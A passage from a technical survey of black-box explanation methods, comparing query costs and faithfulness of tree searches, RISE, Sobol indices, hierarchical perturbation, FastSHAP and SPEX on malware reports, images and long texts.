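| Leaf by leaf, greedy (43 smaller reports) | 72,064 | 8,375 s | 0.12 s | 1 |

With Banzhaf ranking, the search made about one query for every 166 nodes. The explanations averaged 1.33 leaves, so if every explanation has at least one leaf, at least two thirds have exactly one. The greedy search over single leaves always reduced the explanation to one leaf, but it took two hours and 20 minutes per report, and its results cover only the smaller reports.

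The gradient version made four and a half times as many queries as the Banzhaf version but finished in well under half the time. The time a query takes depends heavily on the size of the tree, because the network has to embed every remaining node. Estimating Banzhaf values at the top levels requires running the network on random halves of an enormous report. The gradient version needs only one forward and one backward pass to rank the candidates at a level, and the search can then test small subtrees built from the top-ranked ones. A poor ranking leads to more of these tests, but each is quick. This probably explains the twelvefold difference in time per query, although the averages alone aren't enough to confirm it.

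Someone who runs the network on their own hardware and can read its parameters would therefore prefer the gradient version. If a remote service charges a fixed price per request, the Banzhaf version is cheaper, and the gradients would be unavailable anyway.

If one leaf made the network flag a report whatever else was present, repeated halving would find it in at most 17 queries, but the user doesn't know in advance whether such a leaf exists.

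#### A date in the data

One explanation showed that the classifier was relying on a trace of the collection date, an artefact of how the data had been gathered. A date can separate malicious files from harmless ones only if the two groups come from different periods, so it is not evidence of what a file does. Testing on held-out reports from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because those reports contain the same dates.

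This use demands little of an explanation, as with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. An analyst recognises a date at once when it is one of two leaves on the screen, but could easily overlook it among 99,000 nodes. It makes little difference whether the subtree is the smallest possible.

The single leaves need more careful reading when the question is why a file is dangerous, because they have passed only the deletion test, and that test used a report unlike anything a sandbox produces. "Harmless" verdicts are also difficult to explain, because the invented network above doesn't flag an empty report. The smallest subtree that preserves a harmless verdict is therefore the bare root, which leaves the explanation empty.

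### When pruning a branch loses the answer

A level-by-level search always preserves the original class, because it starts each level with a subtree that the network classifies correctly in this sense and, in the worst case, keeps all the candidates. However, it may not find the shortest explanation.

Suppose another classifier adds up points and flags a report at 2 points or more. In one process, a write to the startup folder adds 2 points and a valid signature subtracts 2. In a second process, contacts with three unknown hosts add 1 point each. The full report scores 3. When the search compares whole processes, the first scores 0 and the second scores 3, so it discards the first. It ends with two of the three hosts, although the startup write alone would have been enough to flag the report.

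It is debatable whether the search made a mistake here. The one-leaf explanation is shorter, but it does not show the signature that cancels the startup write in the actual report. The two hosts better explain why this report was over the threshold, although the startup write would still score better on a count of excess leaves.

Pruning also hides alternatives, as anchors do. If two branches each contain enough evidence, the search keeps only one of them.

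*RACE* (2026) compares coarse and fine searches on graphs with several kinds of connection, called relations. The method looks for a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that alters the prediction. It first searches over whole relations and then refines the result edge by edge. Without the first phase, the success rate was between 0.17 and 0.25 on three datasets, far below the full method's rate. With the first phase alone, it was between 0.17 and 0.34, also lower than with both phases.

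The coarse phase raised the success rate, but each explanation required more edges. In one of the four recurring patterns in the results, the method succeeded only by falling back on a flat search, which suggests that the coarse phase sometimes misses an answer that a search over single edges can find. *RACE* works with graphs and counterfactuals, so its numbers don't transfer to malware reports, but a similar fallback would be easy to add to a search on trees.

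### Attributions at two levels

A minimal subtree either includes a leaf or excludes it, without giving it a weight. Users who want weights may want them at two levels, such as the sentences of a review and the words in each sentence. One could run LIME separately at each level, but the results can contradict each other. For example, the sentence with the largest weight may not contain the word with the largest weight.

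Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property*, estimate both sets of weights together. Let α_*j* be the weight of group *j*, such as a sentence, and β_*jd* the weight of its component *d*, such as a word. The method fits one weighted sum to outputs for masks that remove whole groups and another to outputs for masks that remove single components, subject to the consistency condition

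α_*j* = Σ_*d* β_*jd* for every group *j*.

An iterative algorithm minimises the combined squared error under this condition, and it also allows penalties on large weights.

Substituting the condition into the group-level sum shows where the savings come from. The term for group *j* becomes the sum of its β weights, all switched on or off together. Apart from the penalties, the two regressions are therefore a single regression on the component weights, with extra masks that keep or remove whole groups. Tossing a coin for each component almost never produces such masks. For two sentences of ten words each, the chance of removing one whole sentence and nothing else is about one in 500,000.

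Yoshikawa and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. With *J* groups, *D* components in total, *N*_H group queries and *N*_L component queries, the length of the vector of errors is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

C · √((*J* + *D* + log(1/δ)) / (*N*_H + *N*_L)),

where C is a constant. For a fixed error, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of components. The formula counts both kinds of query alike, although group queries alone can never distinguish two words in the same sentence. The theorem excludes that case by assuming that both sets of masks are informative enough. It also measures the error against the best weighted sum that satisfies the consistency condition, not against the classifier.

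#### How many queries it saves

The first experiment used bags of three to five photographs. A bag was positive if at least one photograph showed a cat, and the components were regions of the photographs. The classifier embedded each photograph with a standard image network, added the embeddings and classified the sum. Its accuracy was 94.5%. Pixel-level labels showed where the cats were, so the researchers could check the region weights against the cats' locations.

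The joint method used 20 group queries and 50 region queries to locate the cats about as well as the next-best methods did with 150 region queries. On the deletion metric, which tracks how the score falls as the highest-weighted regions are removed, it did about as well with 50 region queries as the next-best methods did with 100.

These comparisons leave out the 20 group queries. If a user wants both levels, the totals are 70 against 170 for locating the cats and 70 against 120 for deletion. If a user wants only region weights, plain LIME doesn't need the group queries, so the totals are 70 against 150 and 70 against 100. The method still saves queries, but the reductions are smaller than threefold and twofold.

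The groups were also unusually easy to handle because a bag of three to five photographs has only 8 to 32 group masks, so 20 queries cover much of the possible information. With 20 group queries, nearly all the methods ranked the photographs equally well. With only five, the joint method ranked them most accurately because it also used the region queries.

Medical images can involve much larger bags. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) write in *xMIL* that explanation methods for multiple-instance models in histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, were limited to small bags or ignored interactions between items.

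The second experiment used a language model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. On 1,000 test reviews, the joint method's word weights were better on the deletion metric for every number of word queries tested. Its sentence weights did less well. With five sentence queries, MILLI, a rival method that weights the masks differently, matched or beat them until the number of word queries reached 200. With 50 sentence queries, MILLI stayed ahead.

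One negative review began "do not buy this product" and went on to complain that the items broke easily. With 50 queries at each level, the joint method took three of its five highest-weighted words from the first sentence. A baseline that estimates only word weights and adds them up took all five from the second. The group queries showed that the first sentence mattered, and the consistency condition made the weights of its words reflect this.

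#### When the parts don't add up to the whole

The consistency condition is natural for weighted sums, but correct attributions often violate it, as the Shapley values did when *free* and *prize* became one component. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, trace such conflicts to interactions in which several variables have an effect only together, or in which any one of them is enough. They measure the conflict and propose three metrics for judging whether a group of variables is a sensible unit. An earlier version (2023) defines a group's attribution from the interactions that involve all of its members, rather than requiring it to equal the sum of their separate values.

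A simple case shows how the condition affects the weights. A bag contains a single image of ten regions, and the detector fires only if all ten are present. Group queries alone give the image a weight of 1, while region queries alone give the ten regions a total close to 0. Each result is correct for the masks used. With 20 group queries and 50 region queries, weighted equally and without penalties, the joint regression gives the image a weight of about 0.42. With 300 region queries instead of 50, the weight falls to about 0.11.

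Making more queries therefore doesn't resolve the question, because the answer depends on the proportion of the two kinds. The same happens if any one of the ten regions is enough, except that region queries then produce nearly constant outputs. In the experiments, the condition evidently helped more than it hurt, presumably because the parts of a cat contribute somewhat independently. Malicious behaviour that depends on one process doing two things is closer to the all-or-nothing detector.

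The method is also unsuited to very large trees because it inverts a matrix with one row and one column per component. For 99,000 components, that matrix would need about 78 gigabytes at standard double precision. Yoshikawa and colleagues leave more complex nesting to future work. Until then, a user could first run a level-by-level search and compute weights only for the few branches it keeps.

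## Images: coarser regions, better-chosen masks and trained explainers

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel is a component, there are about 10^15,104 masks, and even removing one component at a time takes 50,177 queries. Dividing the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 regions reduces these numbers to about 5.6 × 10^14 masks and 50 queries. Removing a single pixel hardly ever changes the score noticeably, but removing a whole region is more likely to.

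In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues divided each photograph into 200 superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They recoloured one patch at a time with ten colours drawn from the photograph's own colour distribution. The resulting queries, about 2,000 in total, took three minutes on their graphics card. In their comparison, an earlier pixel-by-pixel method took about 30 minutes and produced noisier maps.

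Grouping pixels into regions loses detail because every pixel in a region gets the same value. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of patches from 100 to 400, the maps showed finer structure but also more noise, because each patch's contribution was smaller.

How a method divides the image also affects the explanation. Superpixels follow colour edges, so a white dog in snow may share a patch with the snow, and no mask can then separate them. A grid ignores edges and cuts through objects. If a classifier relies on an ear that lies where four cells meet, all four share the credit, but moving the grid by half a cell could give all the credit to one cell.

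### RISE: averaging many random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid depending on one fixed grid by shifting it at random. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 mask, keeping each cell with probability one half.
2. Enlarge the mask to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells gradually. The mask now has values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut a 224 by 224 window out of it at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
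4. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the pixels where the mask is low, and query the classifier.
5. Repeat with new masks, and average all the masks, weighting each by the score it produced.

The importance of a pixel λ is therefore

S(λ) = (1 / (*N* · E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ),

where I is the image, M_i is the *i*-th mask, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, here one half. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks *N* by trial, settling on 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image networks. They give two reasons for starting from small masks. Switching pixels on and off independently can change the score a lot for no meaningful reason, and a larger space of masks requires more samples.

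Covert and colleagues point out that, if one ignores the enlargement, S(λ) is the average output when the pixel is kept. For the three-word spam filter, this gives *lottery* a value of 1 and the other two words 0.75 each. A word with no effect would get 0.625, the average output over all masks. With coin-toss masks, a RISE value equals the overall average plus half the Banzhaf value. The two methods therefore rank the components identically, but a RISE map has no natural zero, so a reader can't tell from one number whether a region supports or opposes the decision.

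The formula also adds noise because it divides by the expected number of times a pixel is kept, not the actual number. If the score is 0.8 whatever the mask removes, every pixel should get 0.8, but a pixel that is kept in more masks gets a higher value. With yes/no masks and 8,000 queries, the standard deviation of this error is about 1.1% of the score. That is negligible next to a region with a large effect, but it can speckle a background in which nothing matters. Petsiuk and colleagues show several maps with background noise and attribute it partly to sampling.

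Even so, the maps can clearly reveal a mistake. ResNet50 predicted that a photograph of several sheep also contained a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

To compare methods, the same paper introduced two scores that later work has used widely. The deletion score removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and plots the classifier's probability for the original class as the pixels disappear. It is the area under that curve, so a low score is good. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a high score is good. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, with the number of queries each method made per image:

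| Method | Queries | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a 64-pixel square | about 440 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both scores, but it made eight times as many queries as LIME. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method uses queries more efficiently.

### Measuring variance with Sobol indices

A different approach is to ask how much of the variation in the score each region causes. Engineers and economists have long used Sobol indices for this purpose, and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* applies them to image masks. If all the components vary at random and independently, each component *i* has two indices:

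- The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that *i* causes on its own: Var(E[f | *i*]) / Var(f).
- The total index also includes every interaction that involves *i*. It is the average variance that remains when all the other components are fixed and only *i* varies, divided by Var(f).

With coin-toss masks, the spam filter has these indices:

| Word | First-order index | Total index |
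|---|---|---|
| *lottery* | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| *free* | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| *prize* | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.73, the share of the variation that LIME's weighted sum accounted for. Interactions between words cause the remaining 0.27. The total indices add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every word in it.

The method divides the image into an 11 by 11 grid of regions, so *d* is 121. It draws two sets of *N* masks, A and B. For each region, it makes a copy of A in which only that region's values come from B. It then queries the classifier on A, B and all the copies, which takes *N*(*d* + 2) queries, or 3,936 for *N* = 32. The total index of a region is half the average squared difference between the outputs for A and for the region's copy, divided by the variance of the outputs for A.

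Thirty-two comparisons per region would be very few with ordinary random masks. The method draws its masks from a low-discrepancy sequence, which covers the space of possible masks with fewer gaps and clusters than random draws. Mask values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a mask can dim a region by varying amounts as well as keep or remove it.

The Sobol method reportedly used about half as many queries as RISE (3,936 against 8,000) and took about half as long per image (6.4 seconds against 13.2). It also had slightly better (lower) deletion scores on all four networks tested, for example 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2. With only 492 queries (*N* = 4), its score was 0.151, compared with 0.235 for removing pixels in random order. An eighth of the queries therefore preserved about three quarters of the improvement over random order.

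Another test measured how quickly each method's ranking of regions stabilizes, by correlating it with the same method's ranking after 10,000 queries. With 7 by 7 masks on 500 images, the correlation for Sobol was 0.8 after 1,000 queries and 0.97 after 7,000. For RISE, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. This is good evidence that the Sobol estimates are less noisy, but it doesn't show that they lead to a better explanation, because each method was compared only with its own final result.

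Squaring the differences also discards their direction, so a region that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* offers a signed version, which removes each region once from the full image and takes the sign of the change in score. The signed version often helped on photographs with several kinds of object, where masking another object can cause much of the variance. It made the deletion scores worse on ImageNet, where photographs usually show one object.

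The total index can reveal groups that barely affect the Banzhaf value. For the detector that needs ten regions at once, each region's total index is about 0.5, because the index is divided by the output's variance, which is small. But the index is hard to estimate with few masks. Thirty-two coin-toss masks have a 3% chance of triggering the detector at least once, and if none does, the estimated variance is zero and the index is undefined.

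### Refining only the regions that matter

RISE and the Sobol method use as many queries on empty sky as on the object. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduces hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), which starts with large squares and subdivides only the important ones, much as the level-by-level search does with trees. For a 224-pixel image, HiPe begins with an 8 by 8 grid and replaces overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, each with its own average colour. It adds any fall in the score to a map. It then halves the cell size and continues only where the map reaches the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. The overlap keeps the method from missing features that lie across a boundary.

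HiPe took about 0.95 seconds per explanation, compared with 24 to 26 seconds for RISE on the same graphics card. On COCO photographs, HiPe had a better insertion score than RISE (0.68 against 0.65) but a worse deletion score (0.43 against 0.40).

A simplified version shows when such a search works. Take an 8 by 8 grid, divide it into quarters without overlap, and query the classifier with each quarter removed. Subdivide the quarters whose effect reaches the midpoint for that round, and repeat until the squares are single cells. The opposite search keeps one square at a time and removes everything else. Including one initial query, the results for four classifiers are:

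| What determines the output | Removing one square at a time | Keeping one square at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | finds it in 13 queries | finds it in 13 queries |
| Two cells in different quarters, both necessary | finds both in 21 queries | finds nothing in 85 queries |
| Two cells in different quarters, either one enough | finds nothing in 85 queries | finds both in 21 queries |
| One cell worth 0.4, and twelve worth 0.05 each, four in every other quarter | finds only the strong cell in 13 queries | finds only the strong cell in 13 queries |

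The searches that find nothing take 85 queries because all the effects are zero, so every square ties with the midpoint and the search subdivides all of them. In the last row, the quarter containing the strong cell contributes 0.4 and the others contribute 0.2 each. The midpoint is 0.3, so the search drops the other three quarters, which together account for 60% of the score. Removing single cells takes 65 queries and finds all thirteen.

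Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe misses features in different places whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects, because it changes only one place at a time. RISE can detect these joint effects with enough masks.

Many photographs seem to contain two regions that are each enough to produce the original label. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched for separate regions that each keep the original top label when a plain colour covers the rest of the image. With ResNet50, they found at least two such regions, without overlap, in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. The share was 48% when they also required each region to reach 90% of the original confidence. If removing one of these regions leaves another intact, the label will often stay the same.

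The tool MULTEX divides the image into large random regions, ranks them by their influence and refines them. It repeats this from different starting regions so that the result doesn't depend on a single division. It then moves a circular "searchlight" towards high-ranking areas and enlarges it until the visible pixels alone get the original label. MULTEX took about 15 seconds per image. For one photograph labelled "tennis racket", two of the regions it found contained part of the racket, while a third contained part of the player's shorts and got the label with slightly higher confidence. A method that returns only one region could easily have missed that fault.

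### Explainers trained in advance

All these methods start from scratch on each image. A trained explainer is a second network that learns from many images to produce attributions, then explains a new image in a single pass.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train such a network to output Shapley values. The obvious approach would be to compute the true values for thousands of images and train on those, but this would be extremely expensive. They use the regression behind KernelSHAP instead. At each training step, FastSHAP draws an image x, a class y and a mask s, with the mask probabilities proportional to KernelSHAP's weights. It then adjusts the explainer φ to reduce

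(v(s) − v(none) − sᵀφ(x, y))².

The last term is the sum of the explainer's values for the kept regions. KernelSHAP minimises the same error separately for each image. If the explainer's values also add up to v(all) − v(none), the best possible explainer outputs exact Shapley values, even though it was not trained on any.

One way to enforce that total is to spread any shortfall equally over the components. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the estimates further from the true values, and it improved accuracy on tabular data. They left it out for images, where their explainer produces a 14 by 14 grid of values for each class.

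By default, v(s) comes from another network, of the kind that Frye and colleagues proposed for conditional sampling. It learns to predict the classifier's output for the full image from a masked version, so the classifier itself only processes intact images. The experiment on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, used 9,469 training images. If the scores are stored, this requires one query per image, fewer in total than the Sobol method makes for three images. But the attributions are conditional values, so they don't show what the classifier itself would output for a masked image.

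#### When training pays off

On Imagenette, training took 146.49 minutes. KernelSHAP took 1,089.50 minutes to explain 1,000 images on the same hardware, and FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes. The break-even number of images is the training time divided by the time saved per image:

146.49 / (1.08950 − 0.00004) ≈ 135.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs, training took 693.57 minutes and KernelSHAP ran faster than it did on the larger photographs, so the break-even point is about 1,530 images. The break-even point is also much higher when the alternative is faster than KernelSHAP. The last three rows of this table are only illustrative, because their times come from other graphics cards and test images.

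| Alternative | Time per image | Images before FastSHAP takes less time |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 65 s | 135 |
| RISE | 13.2 s | about 670 |
| Sobol method | 6.4 s | about 1,400 |
| HiPe | 0.95 s | about 9,300 |

A hospital that explains every scan could quickly pass any of these numbers, but someone investigating a few disputed decisions would not, and might have no collection of similar images to train on. The training set can be fairly small, though. FastSHAP still did better than most of the alternatives when trained on a quarter of the Imagenette training data.

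#### When the classifier or the data change

If the owner replaces the classifier, a trained explainer goes on describing the old one. FastSHAP computes its map from the image alone, so replacing the classifier does not change the map. Correcting the total with the new classifier's scores would help little, because it changes every region by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. RISE and the other methods that query the classifier afresh for each explanation need no adjustment. Cooper and colleagues object that a trained explainer must be retrained for each new model and dataset. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, warns that an added explanation module may reflect its own behaviour instead of the model's.

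Changing the data may harm a trained explainer's performance less than changing the classifier. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) took an explainer trained on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets. On average, it agreed with the reference explanations better than a zero-shot model did on all four measures, but worse than the paper's own method, which transfers the ability to explain from one network to another by arithmetic on their parameters. This order held in 37 of 40 comparisons, and in the other three the trained explainer beat the paper's method. Some of what an explainer learns therefore carries over to new images, but the paper's method, which usually did better, needs access to the parameters.

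### What deletion and insertion scores reward

Deletion and insertion scores need no human judgement of which parts of an image the classifier should use. This is an advantage over the "pointing game", another common test, which checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, an accurate explanation fails this test. But deletion and insertion are themselves perturbation experiments, and they suit some explanation methods better than others.

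Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the label. An explanation that ranks all of one dog's pixels first gets an excellent insertion score, because the label appears once that dog is visible. Its deletion score is poor, because the second dog keeps the probability high until its own pixels are removed. An explanation that alternates between the most distinctive parts of both dogs may do the reverse. Both scores also depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size.

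HiPe had the highest insertion score in its comparison. Cooper and colleagues say they expected it to do well because it builds its maps by perturbing the input in much the same way as the scoring does. Similarity to the test also helped in an experiment on film reviews, which removed up to 20 words from each text in order of importance. The method of removing one word at a time, which misses every word of the spam message, beat the Sobol method, even in its signed version, by 0.531 to 0.598 on one network (lower is better). The Sobol masks removed half the words on average, whereas the test began with nearly complete texts. When the masks removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527.

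The choice of replacement pixels matters for the same reason. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image because a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* objects that the first few inserted pixels affect the insertion score disproportionately, so a method has to explore images very unlike the original to score well.

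The FastSHAP experiments used a network trained on masked images to judge the explanations, which makes the test inputs less strange to the judge. It also favours methods that use a similar network to define v(s). KernelSHAP shows how large this effect can be, because Jethani and colleagues ran it both with black replacements and with the trained network. These are the results on Imagenette, where exclusion and inclusion are their versions of deletion and insertion, computed from classification accuracy:

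| Method | Exclusion (lower is better) | Inclusion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, black replacements | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, trained network | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| FastSHAP, trained network | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Changing only the replacement improved KernelSHAP on both measures. FastSHAP was clearly better on exclusion but slightly worse on inclusion. Neither measure shows how close FastSHAP's values are to the true Shapley values, which nobody can compute exactly for 196 regions of a photograph.

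Scores from different papers are not comparable either. RISE has a deletion score of 0.108 in its original paper, 0.127 in the Sobol comparison and 0.40 in the HiPe comparison, because the networks, photographs and classes differ. None of these experiments compares RISE, the Sobol method, HiPe and FastSHAP on the same images with the same number of queries.

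## Long texts: finding a few interactions among many components

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. People use language models to answer questions about contracts, research papers and other long documents. Masking can't be applied directly to a generated answer, because it requires a number that changes when parts of the document are removed, and the answer is text.

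### Scoring an answer

When a model gives a one-word answer, the probabilities of the possible answers can be used to compute a score. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) put a true-or-false question to GPT-4o mini, a model that outsiders can query only through an interface, and used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the score.

For a longer answer, they hold the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the masked input. If the answer consists of the tokens r_1 to r_T, the score is their average log-probability:

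score = (1/T) Σ log p(r_t | masked input, r_1, …, r_(t−1)).

Suppose the model names "Illinois" as the state whose law governs a contract, and masking one clause lowers the probability of that token from 0.9 to 0.3. The score falls by ln 3, or about 1.1. But the score depends on the original wording, so it can also fall if a mask leads the model to write "Illinois law" instead, even though the meaning is the same. A fall also doesn't show which answer replaced the original.

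The calculation needs an interface that reports probabilities for text the user supplies. If the interface returns only generated text, the user has to compare answers instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, use a small second network to turn each answer into an embedding, and score it by its similarity to the original answer's embedding. This loses information in two ways. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 usually leaves the most likely answer unchanged, so the similarity, like a label, doesn't change. The similarity also depends on the second network, which may give "pull the lever" and "do not pull the lever" very similar embeddings.

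Alternatively, one can sample the model's output tokens and record whether the answer matches the original. One sampled answer per mask is enough to estimate an average over masks, but sampling adds randomness, so more masks are needed.

### The price of one explanation

A method that makes 10,000 queries about a document of 100,000 tokens sends up to a billion input tokens. At the prices in Liu, Yu and colleagues' 2025 list, that input would cost up to $2,500 with GPT-4o ($2.50 per million tokens) or $270 with DeepSeek V3 ($0.27 per million). With GPT-4o, 10,000 answers of 20 tokens each would add $2, at an output price of $10 per million tokens.

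Deleting half of the text halves the input and the cost of processing it. Kang and colleagues instead replace each removed word with a placeholder token, which barely reduces the cost.

Reusing earlier computation can also help, but only when two inputs begin with the same text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) removes one passage at a time, so each query shares everything before that passage with the original. In theory this saves about half of the computation, and in practice it made the method 1.6 times faster. Random masks share much less, because even among 10,000 coin-toss masks, a mask typically agrees with its closest match on only the first 13 or so components. In a document with 1,000 components, reuse therefore saves little more than 1% of the computation.

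### A double negative

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why weights for single words are not enough. The scores below are invented. Positive scores mean praise and negative scores mean criticism. The last column shows the weighted sum that best fits the four scores.

| Words kept | Score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| *never* and *fails* | 3 | 1.5 |
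| *never* only | −1 | 0.5 |
| *fails* only | −1 | 0.5 |
| neither | 1 | −0.5 |

Both words have Shapley and Banzhaf values of 1, so *fails* appears positive. The weighted sum has the wrong sign in three of the four rows. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern in a real classifier, where methods that don't model interactions gave both words positive weights.

A regression can include a term for every pair of components, but 100 components form 4,950 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 components.

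Identifying one pair among 499,500 takes only about 19 bits, so an information limit like the one Karakaya and Ercetin derive for single components doesn't rule out long texts. The difficulty is finding the pair without listing all the others.

### Fourier terms

Let s_i be +1 if a mask keeps component *i* and −1 if it removes it. Any function of the masks is then a sum with one term for every set T of components:

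f(mask) = Σ_T F(T) · (product of s_i over the components in T).

The coefficient F(T) is the average, over all masks, of the output multiplied by that product. For the double negative, the formula gives

f = 0.5 + 0.5 s_never + 0.5 s_fails + 1.5 s_never s_fails.

With both words kept, this adds up to 3. With one of them removed, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. (The SPEX formulas use the opposite sign for s_i, which reverses the sign of terms with an odd number of components.)

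These are called Fourier terms, by analogy with the waves that add up to a sound. Each non-constant term's share of the variation in the output is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all such squares. The pair's term therefore accounts for 1.5² / (0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 82% of the variation. It doesn't affect either word's Shapley value, because Shapley values depend only on terms with an odd number of components.

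Earlier sections used products of zeros and ones instead of Fourier terms. Unlike Fourier terms, these products amplify small errors in the outputs, and Kang and colleagues say an earlier method of theirs failed in practice because it used them.

A function is sparse if a few of its terms account for nearly all the variation. Two recent papers give evidence that language models are roughly sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that most interactions are close to zero. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a model's outputs on all masked inputs.

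A method for long texts needs the number of important interactions to stay small, not just their percentage. Three per cent of the interactions among 10 components is about 31, but among 100 components it is about 4 × 10^28.

### SPEX: masks from an error-correcting code

SPEX (Spectral Explainer), published in February 2025, looks for the large Fourier terms without listing the candidates. It first draws 8 random sets of components. Each of the 2^8 = 256 possible selections of these sets defines a mask, which keeps the components that belong to an odd number of the selected sets.

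Applying the Fourier formula to the 256 outputs produces 256 sums. Each interaction contributes to exactly one sum, determined by whether it shares an odd or even number of components with each of the 8 sets. If few interactions are large, many of the sums contain only one large interaction.

To identify that interaction, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with a fixed group of components flipped in every mask, from kept to removed or the reverse. The interaction's contribution changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its components, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even.

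Some of these answers will be wrong, because the small terms in the same sum act as noise. Engineers handle similar errors in messages sent over a bad line by adding redundant digits, which let the receiver reconstruct the message even when some digits arrive wrong. SPEX takes its groups from BCH codes, a standard family of these error-correcting codes, and decodes the answers with the standard algorithm. At the settings Kang and colleagues chose, decoding is certain to succeed if the number of wrong answers plus the number of components in the interaction is at most five. Success is therefore guaranteed with up to three wrong answers for a pair, but only with no wrong answers for an interaction of five components.

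SPEX repeats the whole procedure with three independent draws of the 8 sets. If there are 80 large interactions, each has about a 73% chance of being alone in its sum in a given draw, and about a 2% chance of sharing its sum in all three. Once SPEX identifies an interaction, it subtracts that interaction's contribution from every sum that contains it, which may leave another interaction alone.

For inputs of 974 to 1,992 components, SPEX uses the original masks plus 55 flipped groups, so it makes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. Doubling the number of components adds only 3,840 queries. The masks don't depend on earlier outputs, so all the queries can run in parallel. But on the document of 100,000 tokens, divided into 1,000 passages, the queries would cost about $8,600 at $2 per million tokens.

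#### How well it predicts the outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two sets of questions: HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting or adding. The components were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. The researchers measured faithfulness on 10,000 new random masks per text as R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the explanation predicts.

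| Text | SPEX | LIME | Listing all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 (up to four words) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 (pairs) |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 (pairs) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | not feasible |

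Kang and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% over methods without interactions, which matches the result for the longest reviews (an R² of 0.71 against 0.59). Across all the lengths where listing pairs was not feasible, the gain in R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.24.

The explanations of the longest reviews used an average of only 82 of the more than 10^300 possible terms, but they missed 29% of the variation. That 29% could come from many small terms or from large ones that SPEX didn't find.

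The test masks also remove about half of the words, which favours methods that learn from similar masks. KernelSHAP's R² on the longest reviews was −17, far worse than always predicting the average. This is not a reason to reject Shapley values, because they aren't meant to predict outputs for such masks.

In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations list sentences but not their interactions. The match therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly described how they combine.

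### ProxySPEX: boosted trees as an intermediate step

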